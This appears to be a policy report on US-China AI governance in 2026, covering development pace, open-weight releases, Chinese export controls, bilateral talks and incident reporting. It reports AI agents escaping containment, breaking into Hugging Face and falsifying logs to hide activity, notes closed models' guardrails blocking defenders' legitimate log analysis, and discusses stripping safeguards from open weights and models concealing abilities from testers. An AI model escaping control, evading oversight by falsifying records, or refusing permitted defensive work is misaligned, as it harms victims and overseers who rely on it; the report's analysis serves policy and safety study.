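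Opinion on slowing development doesn't divide neatly by country. Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*, a commentary that praises China's governance initiatives, argues for slowing down while there are no rules. In the West, Thorbecke rejects the doomsday talk but still wants a slower race. Neither government supports a slowdown. Lee notes that Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold talks on AI risks, but neither side agreed to slow anything down.

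### Will the warnings come early enough?

Whether development should slow depends mainly on whether warning signs will appear early enough for regulators to deal with dangerous systems case by case. If they will, Gao and Gong have the better argument, because a general limit on the pace of development would give up useful progress for little extra safety. But if the first clear sign could be a system that nobody can stop, it makes sense to slow down before there is proof of danger.

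The events of 2026 partly support both answers. The agents' escapes gave warning and did limited damage, companies disclosed them, and OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they worked. That is roughly how Gong's aviation model should operate.

But people weren't quick to notice. OpenAI's agents were on the open internet for days, and Hugging Face's own staff had to detect and contain the attack. Anthropic later found that it was struggling to check new training environments as fast as it created them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said it is getting harder to determine how capable the best models are. Concordia AI found in its monitoring that safety on loss of control had stagnated in early 2026.

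Some Chinese specialists share this worry. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, said in Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026) that finding and fixing faults in finished systems is "becoming increasingly inadequate". He added that waiting for damage could have severe consequences. His company would gain from more safety work, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives.

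Recursive self-improvement makes it harder for regulation to keep up. TC260 revises its Framework once a year. If a company finished a new frontier model every two months, six generations would appear between revisions, and each might be better than the last at building the next. Case-by-case regulation could still work at that speed, but only if regulators can act within weeks and know what companies are doing inside their laboratories. Neither government knows what the other country's companies are doing inside theirs. Thorbecke cites Qian's view that China is further along in self-improvement than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms.

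Several kinds of evidence could move the argument:

- **Lead time.** Companies could record when a dangerous behaviour first appeared in testing, when someone noticed it, and when the behaviour first caused trouble outside. Consistent gaps of many months would favour Gao and Gong. Gaps of a few days, or incidents with no earlier sign, would favour a speed limit.
- **Hidden faults.** One team could train a model to conceal a known dangerous ability and ask an independent team to find it. If good testers usually failed, regulators could not rely on tests to pick out the dangerous systems.
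- **Results from waiting.** Anthropic already keeps its frontier models out of capability research for 14 days. It could publish what its staff found in that time that earlier tests had missed. If they rarely found anything, the case for a longer legal wait would be weaker, unless the hidden-fault tests showed that testers miss a lot.
- **The size of the jumps.** Evaluators could compare each model with its predecessor as AI does more of the research. Steady gains would give regulators time to adjust. A sudden leap, of the kind TC260 described in 2025, would be strong evidence for slowing down, though it might arrive too late to be useful.

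American companies hold most of this evidence because they have the most capable models and have disclosed the most incidents. Chinese experts who want the pace of development to depend on evidence would need access to it, and Chinese developers would need to publish their own. OpenAI has asked the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models behaved in July. If Moonshot cooperated with a similar outside review of Kimi K3's escape, the two sides could compare the cases.

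## Open-weight models: safeguard or spread of danger

A company that finds a fault in a closed model can change it or take it offline. Moonshot can't do this with Kimi K3, because anyone who has downloaded the weights (the model's trained parameters) can keep using them. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that withdrawing a model after release would have no practical effect, since copies would still be online. People who fear catastrophic misuse see this as the main danger of open weights, while many users see it as the main attraction because nobody can take the model away from them.

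Open-weight models divide China and the United States because their companies have mostly made opposite choices. Many leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs closed. A rule against publishing weights would therefore hurt China much more than the United States.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its safeguards. Users can remove the model's refusals by training it a little further on answers to questions it used to decline. Lawfare cites research from May 2026 which found that people could strip the safeguards from open-weight models quickly and easily. The classifiers that screen requests to a closed model run on the company's servers, so someone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. The developer also can't see what people ask a downloaded model,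 so it won't notice if a user spends a week on questions about growing a virus, and there is no account for it to close.

Refusal tests are therefore less informative for open models than for closed ones. Somebody could retrain even Muse Glimmer, the strictest model in Reflection AI's comparison, to stop refusing. Refusals still stop casual misuse, but the risk from a determined group depends on how much knowledge the model contains.

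The Western safety case is that a developer shouldn't publish the weights of a model that could give thousands of strangers serious help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, because the release can't be undone. This case applies only to models with such dangerous capabilities. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) argues that technical safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society could make open models safer. It estimates that the best open models are about 15 percent behind closed ones in performance. That lag lets defenders use the stronger closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download anything comparable, provided the closed models don't refuse such work.

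### The Chinese case for openness

Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In the same speech, he called for tighter controls on AI.

Chinese officials present open models as a way for poorer countries to share in AI. The Jamestown Foundation reports that 29 countries became founding members of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched at the conference. The organisation promises to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries. Free weights alone don't close it, because a country that can't afford 64 specialised chips can't run Kimi K3 on its own hardware. But it can rent the model from the cheapest hosting company, and it can run smaller open models itself.

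Independence from American companies is a stronger argument for open weights. In June 2026, a US government order against Anthropic cut foreign users off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks. A hospital that had built its systems on a downloaded model would have kept its access. The argument applies equally to dependence on Chinese companies, provided the hospital has the weights and isn't renting access from a Chinese provider.

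Open weights also allow more people to examine a model. Reflection AI could test eight Chinese models beside its own without asking for special access. But an inspector would also want the training data, which developers rarely publish, and reading the weights doesn't reveal what a model will do. Outsiders learn mostly by running tests, which a company could also allow without releasing its weights.

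China also benefits from open releases. Tech Policy Press notes that they have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may make its users view China more favourably. Companies have mixed feelings about openness. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, reports that, according to technicians at Moonshot, the company's research team favoured open release, while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model.

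### What GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face

Supporters of open models got their best example from an American company, Hugging Face, after its July break-in. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attackers' logs with leading closed models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send the stolen passwords and keys in the logs outside the company.

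Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, told this story to the UN Security Council on 23 September. "We were attacked by AI but, more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He argued that the biggest risk was "asymmetry" rather than powerful AI itself, with attackers having better AI than defenders, and a handful of companies and countries having better AI than everyone else. Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that he expected attacks to come increasingly from closed systems and defences to rely more on open tools. Delangue has an interest in this argument because his company's business depends on hosting open models, just as Anthropic has an interest in the opposite argument.

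How much GLM-5.2 helped is disputed. *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Delangue's claim that open-source AI helped his team fight off the attack. Hugging Face's head of machine learning said the model had helped contain the attack very quickly. ChinaTalk concludes that the team mostly used the model to investigate the attack afterwards, and quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the technical reports and found no evidence that open models gave much real-time defence. The state news agency Xinhua nevertheless wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day".

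Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, thought the episode showed that organisations in fields such as finance and healthcare need models they can run and control themselves, because they can't upload sensitive data to someone else's server in an emergency. He didn't think it proved that Chinese models were better than American ones.

That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether companies should publish their most dangerous models. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job, though it was not at the frontier in July. American companies could also approve defenders in advance, and OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Registration would have got Hugging Face past the guardrails, though it would still have had to send the confidential logs to another company. Hugging Face wrote that its experience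 was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

### Restraint by Z.ai and Moonshot

Until the summer of 2026, Beijing let companies release almost any open-weight model they chose. Tech Policy Press infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, because they could have stopped it and did not.

Z.ai was the first to hesitate publicly about releasing a model's weights. On 14 August it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners tested the model during that time, and that Z.ai then released it under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. On 17 August, OpenAI's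 president, Greg Brockman, warned publicly about open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available.

According to Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. Z.ai says hacking ability grew faster than it expected, and the new model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting security flaws. This matters for any future rule because a model's ability to do harm can grow sharply while its size stays the same, and its developer may not foresee the increase.

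Moonshot tried a different method in October, removing hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. In The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

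Leaving dangerous knowledge out of an open model's training data is a better safeguard than teaching the model to refuse, because a user who wants the knowledge back has to find the data and train the model on it. But the effect was modest. K3.1 Pro failed twice as much of the test as the unfiltered version but still did better than its predecessor, so its release would give attackers a stronger Moonshot model than before. Moonshot's promise is also weaker than it sounds, because if the "absolute frontier" includes closed American models, the company could publish almost anything it can currently build.

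Both companies made small sacrifices, but neither kept a model closed. Z.ai lost two weeks, and Moonshot lost some performance that it could have advertised.

### The October export controls

The Chinese government had been considering limits of its own. Transpacifica cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. According to the National Law Review, the ministries took comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately.

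The table follows the account by Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, of how the draft would treat AI.

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Export banned | AI that is highly successful at producing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself; models trained on the most sensitive class of data; frontier agents for the military, core government work or critical infrastructure; the most accurate tools for detecting deepfakes in cross-border data |
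| Licence required | Weights and other core technology of frontier models; tools that find and exploit software flaws; frontier agents; AI chip designs; technology for very large computing clusters |
| Automatic licence | Open release of technology that would otherwise need an ordinary licence |
| No licence | Use of a model through an app or a paid connection to the developer's servers; technology that is already public |

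According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model counts as frontier if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. The training threshold is the same as California's, and the ministry said it had consulted international practice. No released Chinese model had reached that threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much computing. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, met the size threshold.

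Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, called the controls "not the end of open weight". Colville agrees because the licence is automatic, which the ministry described as immediate reporting and export. He thinks Beijing mainly wants to monitor releases, since open models are central to its AI strategy. Early practice supports this view. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open release within a week.

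Automatic licences may not be instant. Colville notes that those for imported goods usually take ten working days, and that China has no established procedure for technology. Officials could also delay licences at will. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that this power is the draft's real purpose. The draft also covers chip designs and ways of combining different makers' chips, which pose no obvious risk of misuse. And it requires a licence for weights, which would make foreign users independent of a Chinese provider, but not for paid access, which keeps them dependent on one.

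The commerce ministry gives safety reasons for the controls. Its spokesperson warned in Global Times that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure, and said the controls would help keep AI under human control. The ministry is probably motivated by both safety and industrial policy. Safety seems to explain the ban on the strongest hacking systems, though much of the rest looks like industrial policy.

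For catastrophic risk, the ban matters more than the licences. Colville describes the automatic licence as applying only to restricted technology, so an open model that met the hacking criteria could not legally be exported. Since anyone can download published weights, that would in effect forbid open release. But the draft exempts whatever is already public, which, as ChinaTalk observes, gives companies a reason to rush out new models before the rule is final.

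### Could one rule work for both sides?

Officials in both countries have reason to want a shared rule on open-weight releases. Lawfare suggests that neither government is likely to be happy once anyone can download a powerful hacking tool. Such a rule would also be easier to check than a limit on training, because a company can't publish weights secretly and any government can test what it downloads, although by then the model is already public. The rule would achieve little if it covered only Chinese or only American developers, because one careless release undoes everyone else's restraint.

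Mandatory tests before release would be the easiest rule to agree on. According to Just Security, Anthropic has called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Other American companies, which want to keep access to the open models already available, have asked for "proportionate safeguards". Testers of open models would first have to remove the model's refusals, as attackers will, so a test that measured only refusals would be almost useless. The cost would fall hardest on universities and small developers, unless the rule applied only to models near the frontier. The rule would also have to set consequences for a bad result, because otherwise a company with a dangerous model would lose nothing.

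Staged release, as Z.ai practised it, gives defenders a head start. It works well against hacking, because software companies can fix flaws before attackers get the model. It helps much less against biological threats, because two weeks is too short to develop a vaccine, let alone distribute it. The developer would lose a little time in a fast market, but organisations that aren't vetted partners would lose more, and someone has to choose the partners. If a Chinese company chose only Chinese partners, American banks and hospitals would have no time to prepare before the model was published. Chinese organisations would have the same problem if an American company chose only American partners.

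Withholding the weights of models above a threshold would do the most to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be the hardest measure to accept. Chinese companies would lose their main way of winning users abroad, and poorer countries would lose the best models they can control. American developers of open models, such as Reflection AI and Nvidia, would also lose out. Companies that sell closed models would gain, so a threshold proposed by one of them, such as Anthropic, would meet suspicion both in Beijing and at Hugging Face.

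The losses depend on what the threshold measures. A limit on size or computing power would cover large harmless models but miss small dangerous ones. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than a sixth of China's proposed size limit. A limit relative to the frontier, like Moonshot's, would rise every time an American company released a stronger model. A fixed limit on particular abilities would affect far fewer models, and the two sides are already moving towards one for hacking. China's draft would ban the export of the most capable systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic require users to register for theirs.

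Nothing similar exists yet for pathogens. The same Chinese draft bans the export of certain techniques for genetically modifying pathogens or making them more dangerous, but the AI items that Colville lists include no limit on models that could teach those techniques. Most users would lose nothing from such a limit. It would mainly hurt vaccine researchers in countries without easy access to closed models, though a rule could let them use the withheld model through a supervised service. They would then depend on a foreign company again, so they would need some assurance that neither Washington nor Beijing could cut them off.

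## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and why it is little

The two governments would have to negotiate about AI in some detail to write a shared rule on open-weight models, and they have barely started. Since 2024 they have agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two countries should hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In November 2026 the American side announced a further agreement on military decisions, but the Chinese account of the same meeting was much vaguer. None of this limits what a company in either country may build or release.

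### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The official talks grew out of a meeting between President Biden and Xi Jinping in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva the following May.

Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. They said Chinese officials dismissed the Americans' concerns about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and soon turned to export controls. The meeting did not produce an emergency line. The only participant the newspaper names is Daniel Remler, an American who led AI policy at the State Department, so a Chinese account might put the blame elsewhere.

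Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gives two explanations for the Chinese response. He says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also says they were less "AGI-pilled" than Americans, meaning less convinced that human-level AI would soon transform the world. Loss of control therefore seemed abstract to them and not very relevant to how China was using AI.

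If Chinese officials doubted the danger, events could change their minds, and Xi's speech in July 2026 suggests that this has partly happened. But if they feared that an American proposal was a trap, more evidence of danger wouldn't help much, because the proposal could still leave China permanently in second place.

Remler doubts that Chinese leaders were ever as uninterested in AGI as they claimed. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that some have said they may never catch up because they lack computing power. He attributes China's focus on practical applications at least partly to its being behind.

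Biden and Xi had more success in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said this before, according to the NPR report *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (KIOS, 2024). Sullivan later called it "a breaking of the seal".

The agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could still let AI analyse radar data or recommend a target to the person who decides. It also includes no way to verify compliance. Neither government was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so the promise probably required little change to their plans.

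Still, the two governments reached the Lima agreement during a dispute over chips. Xi spent much of his opening statement on technology and criticised America's "small yard, high fences" policy, while Biden's team was urging the incoming administration to keep its export controls. The agreement is therefore evidence that they can agree on something specific without first settling that dispute, at least when neither has to give anything up.

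Sullivan says he advised Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they didn't seem particularly interested.

### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's attitude. Its hacking ability alarmed officials in both capitals, and before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 they quietly explored reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior American official said the White House wanted to "open up a conversation" about one but had not decided how formal it should be.

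During the visit, from 13 to 15 May, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI safety protocols, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the new dialogue on American television. Observers disagreed about the value of these talks. Fudan University concluded that the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. The introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, DigiChina's collection of specialists' views, called the promise of the new channels "uncertain".

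The next public step came four months later, on Sunday 20 September, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. In remarks the next day, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026), Bessent said the two sides had discussed a mechanism called the US-China AI Dialogue and had agreed to meet again. He said the United States had also "proposed" a way for each country to notify the other of incidents, but he did not say that China had accepted it.

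China accepted it within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Shortly before the main meeting, Trump ruled out new limits and added, "That is China's position also." Xi's public remarks that day don't support that claim. He put AI first among the subjects for the two countries to discuss, and said they had the ability and the responsibility to keep it under human control.

On 26 September both governments published lists of what they had agreed. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight points, after cooperation against drugs and before the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter if an AI incident looked like an attack, although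 the ministry didn't connect it with AI.

### Two accounts of the same meetings

The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times quotes it in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The table compares the American and Chinese lists, then each side's statements about the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

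| Meeting and subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which both leaders agreed to use | AI |
| Washington: the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Washington: next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Washington: incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
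| Shenzhen: human control | No major military operation without a person involved | AI should always remain under human control |
| Shenzhen: next steps | The leaders will work together on sensible rules for AI | The two countries should communicate and coordinate more on safety risks |

The Washington texts match closely except on the name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this and said it "respects the US side's wording", which politely avoids adopting the term.

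The difference in names is mostly harmless because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But most people in the field use it for systems far more capable than humans. If a future official read the American text that way, a channel for "SI incidents" would cover none of the accidents that have happened so far.

The accounts of Shenzhen differ in substance. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI, and The Straits Times presents this as one of the main results of the trip. His wording changed during the interview. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that people must be involved before either country launches a "major military operation".

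These are different promises. A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle has made a military decision, but few people would call the attack a major operation. The first version would restrict such drones and the last would probably allow them. Bessent didn't say which decisions are covered or what a person has to do to count as "involved".

The Chinese account is more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Reuters report on Xinhua's account, carried by The Straits Times as *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), contains no other statement on AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's remark in nearly the same words.

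Bessent may have described a private understanding that China preferred not to publish, or he may have turned Xi's usual phrase about human control into a specific military commitment. The public evidence doesn't show which. In Lima, China itself made the statement about nuclear weapons. Until it makes a similar statement about other military decisions, the Shenzhen agreement is best treated as an American claim.

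Describing the Shenzhen talks, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety reasons and would work together on reasonable rules, according to the Taiwanese news site United Daily News. This was surprising given his position in September. In its readout, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*) reported no major breakthrough.

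### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. An exchange on testing would have gone further than anything the two governments had done before.

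It is unclear whether such an exchange took place. According to The Korea Times, the White House was probably referring to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen when it promised an exchange by November. If so, both governments kept their word, because Trump and Xi did discuss AI there. But their meeting lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and they also had to cover trade, Taiwan and drugs, so they can't have compared test methods in any depth.

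Trade officials left a clearer record. The two leaders chartered a Board of Trade in May, at the same summit where they agreed to talk about AI. The board first met, by video, on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting and plans for a working group on agriculture.

The incident channel was probably also still a plan in early December. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, and nothing in Reuters' reports from Shenzhen suggests that it has opened since. Trump and Xi expect to meet again later in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

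### Why the talks have produced so little

The two governments have rarely sent people with the same job to discuss the same problem. In Geneva, technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American side, while a Foreign Ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side. The Americans wanted to discuss dangerous AI, while the Chinese wanted to discuss access to chips.

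In 2026 the delegations matched better, but mainly because both were made up of economic negotiators. Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng handle trade. United Daily News's list of officials at Shenzhen includes China's finance and foreign ministers and the American secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury. Nobody on the list comes from the CAC, China's main AI regulator. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department houses CAISI, which tests models, but he was also there as one of the officials responsible for chip controls.

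Leaders listen to their senior economic officials, who can start a dialogue on testing but will need specialists to conduct it.

#### Each side fears a trap

American officials have their own version of the suspicion Sullivan describes. They remember China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity talks under President Obama. Both led to agreements that Washington later believed had put American companies at a disadvantage. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind.

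Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says some people in the American AI community also wonder whether China's focus on practical applications is a "fake out" to cover for a secret AGI programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". But the newspaper reports that most insiders think Beijing's guidance to its companies reflects what it really wants.

If only American companies are racing to build AGI, a Chinese negotiator can say that the danger comes from America and that Washington should deal with it. American negotiators would then be asking China for promises about something it says it isn't doing, while their own companies kept doing it.

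#### AI shares a table with trade and chips

The New York talks covered trade as well as AI, and the Washington summit also produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Linking AI to trade probably helped at first by putting AI on the leaders' agenda, but it also means a dispute over another issue can interrupt the safety talks.

The November rule on renting chips didn't disrupt the Shenzhen meeting, but the dispute isn't over, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If China retaliated by restricting rare earth exports, the same officials would have to both manage the crisis and set up the AI channel.

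George Chen of The Asia Group expects both sides to start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. That is sensible for the relationship as a whole, but it could delay talks on AI.

#### Nobody has said what the channel is for

Neither government has published a definition of an "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that what each side would tell the other is also unclear. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would sit at each end of the line (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

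Neither government has publicly named the people or offices responsible for the channel. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said before the Washington summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it. An ordinary diplomat could pass on a message about a rogue agent but might not be able to answer technical questions about it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the countries' AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

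#### The companies are missing

Governments don't run most frontier models, so a company will usually be the first to know when one escapes. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

Nearly 700 AI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. OpenAI took days to say publicly that the agents were its own. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, an American official with a working hotline might have had nothing useful to tell Beijing during those days.

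American state laws already require some reports, but the duties vary by state and don't include warning a foreign government. China's regulators have more power to demand information from companies. But a Chinese company might hesitate to report an embarrassing failure if it thought officials would pass the details to Washington, and an American company would have the same worry about Beijing. Triolo says whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

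AI companies haven't had a visible part in the official talks. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI executives were on the guest list for Xi's state dinner at the White House, but it describes only officials at the negotiations.

### Are such talks worth having?

The best argument for the channel is that it could prevent an accident from turning into a conflict. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. He says it is unclear how the government responsible would assure the other that it wasn't attacking. Australia has already reported a similar incident, saying that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack by the United States, but Beijing would have much more.

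A message alone might not be enough, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident. The receiving side would want evidence, such as the agents' logs and instructions, and a way to check that the activity had stopped. It would be more likely to believe that evidence if it already knew the people sending it. This supports Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before a crisis begins. All three work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit that also promotes a global crisis communications system.

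The history of other hotlines gives some reason to doubt that one for AI would work. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. An AI hotline could fail in the same way if Beijing refused to answer in protest. Political disputes might not interrupt regular technical contact as easily, though nobody has tested this.

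Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. He thought the limited results of the Washington summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers a "grand bargain" very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, contrary to the common fear that a large lead makes Washington uninterested.

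The case against the talks is that they let both governments appear to be acting on the risk while they keep racing. Before the Washington summit, American lawmakers and AI executives had urged Trump to pursue a safety framework with Xi. Trump ruled out limits before the meeting and came away with a dialogue and a promised hotline, which he could offer to those critics as progress. Xi could present himself as the responsible leader without restraining any Chinese company. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

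This is a largely accurate description of what has happened so far. No public agreement requires either country to test, delay or withhold a model, so people who think development must slow down shouldn't count any of these meetings as a step towards a slowdown.

But using talks as cover does harm only if the governments would otherwise have done something better, and there is little sign that they would have. Between Lima and the alarm over Mythos, the two governments had no active AI dialogue to use as cover, and they didn't slow down then either. A working channel would also create some pressure at home, because a government that has promised to report incidents has to find out about them. That would give American officials a reason to support a federal reporting rule, which the United States doesn't have.

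The two explanations predict different behaviour over the next few months. Governments that mainly want political cover can stop at the announcement. If they intend to use the channel, they will have to name the offices at each end, give them technical staff and rehearse a call. They can do all this without sharing a model or settling the chip dispute, so if they haven't done it by mid-2027, the sceptics will have the better argument.

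## Where common standards might form

The US-China incident channel will be hard to use until both governments agree on what counts as an incident. A shared definition is one of the most useful common standards they could write, and probably the easiest. The other main candidates are tests for biological misuse, minimum safeguards for AI agents, and requirements for developers to meet before releasing a powerful model.

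All of these are modest compared with an arms control treaty. At a Brookings event in October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate arms control, so standards and guidelines might be more realistic.

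The table puts the same questions to each candidate.

| Candidate | Do both sides have a rule to build on? | Would sharing reveal secrets? | Could the other side check? | Who would object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions and reporting | Yes, but the definitions differ | Few, such as the existence of an unreleased model | Partly, because a foreign victim has its own records | Companies that fear embarrassment or lawsuits |
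| Tests for biological misuse | A legal duty in the EU, mostly company practice in the US, mostly research in China | Yes, the test questions | Yes for open-weight models, but closed ones need special access | Developers with weak safeguards, security officials |
| Minimum safeguards for agents | Guidance and a draft standard in China, general duties in the West | Few, apart from weaknesses in sandboxes | Yes for products, no for laboratory prototypes | Companies in a hurry to sell agents |
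| Duties before release | Yes, but China's mostly concern content | Some test results and company plans | The documents, but not whether companies follow them | The Trump administration, some developers in both countries |

### What counts as an incident

Four existing rules show how much the definitions differ. Most of the details come from Zhang and colleagues and AI Safety in China, and California's 15-day limit comes from The Paypers.

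| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's emergency response guidelines, 2025 | Harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, at four levels of severity | None reported | Chinese regulators |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | State authorities |
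| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same text as California's | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including disrupted infrastructure and cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, other limits for other harms | The European Commission's AI Office |

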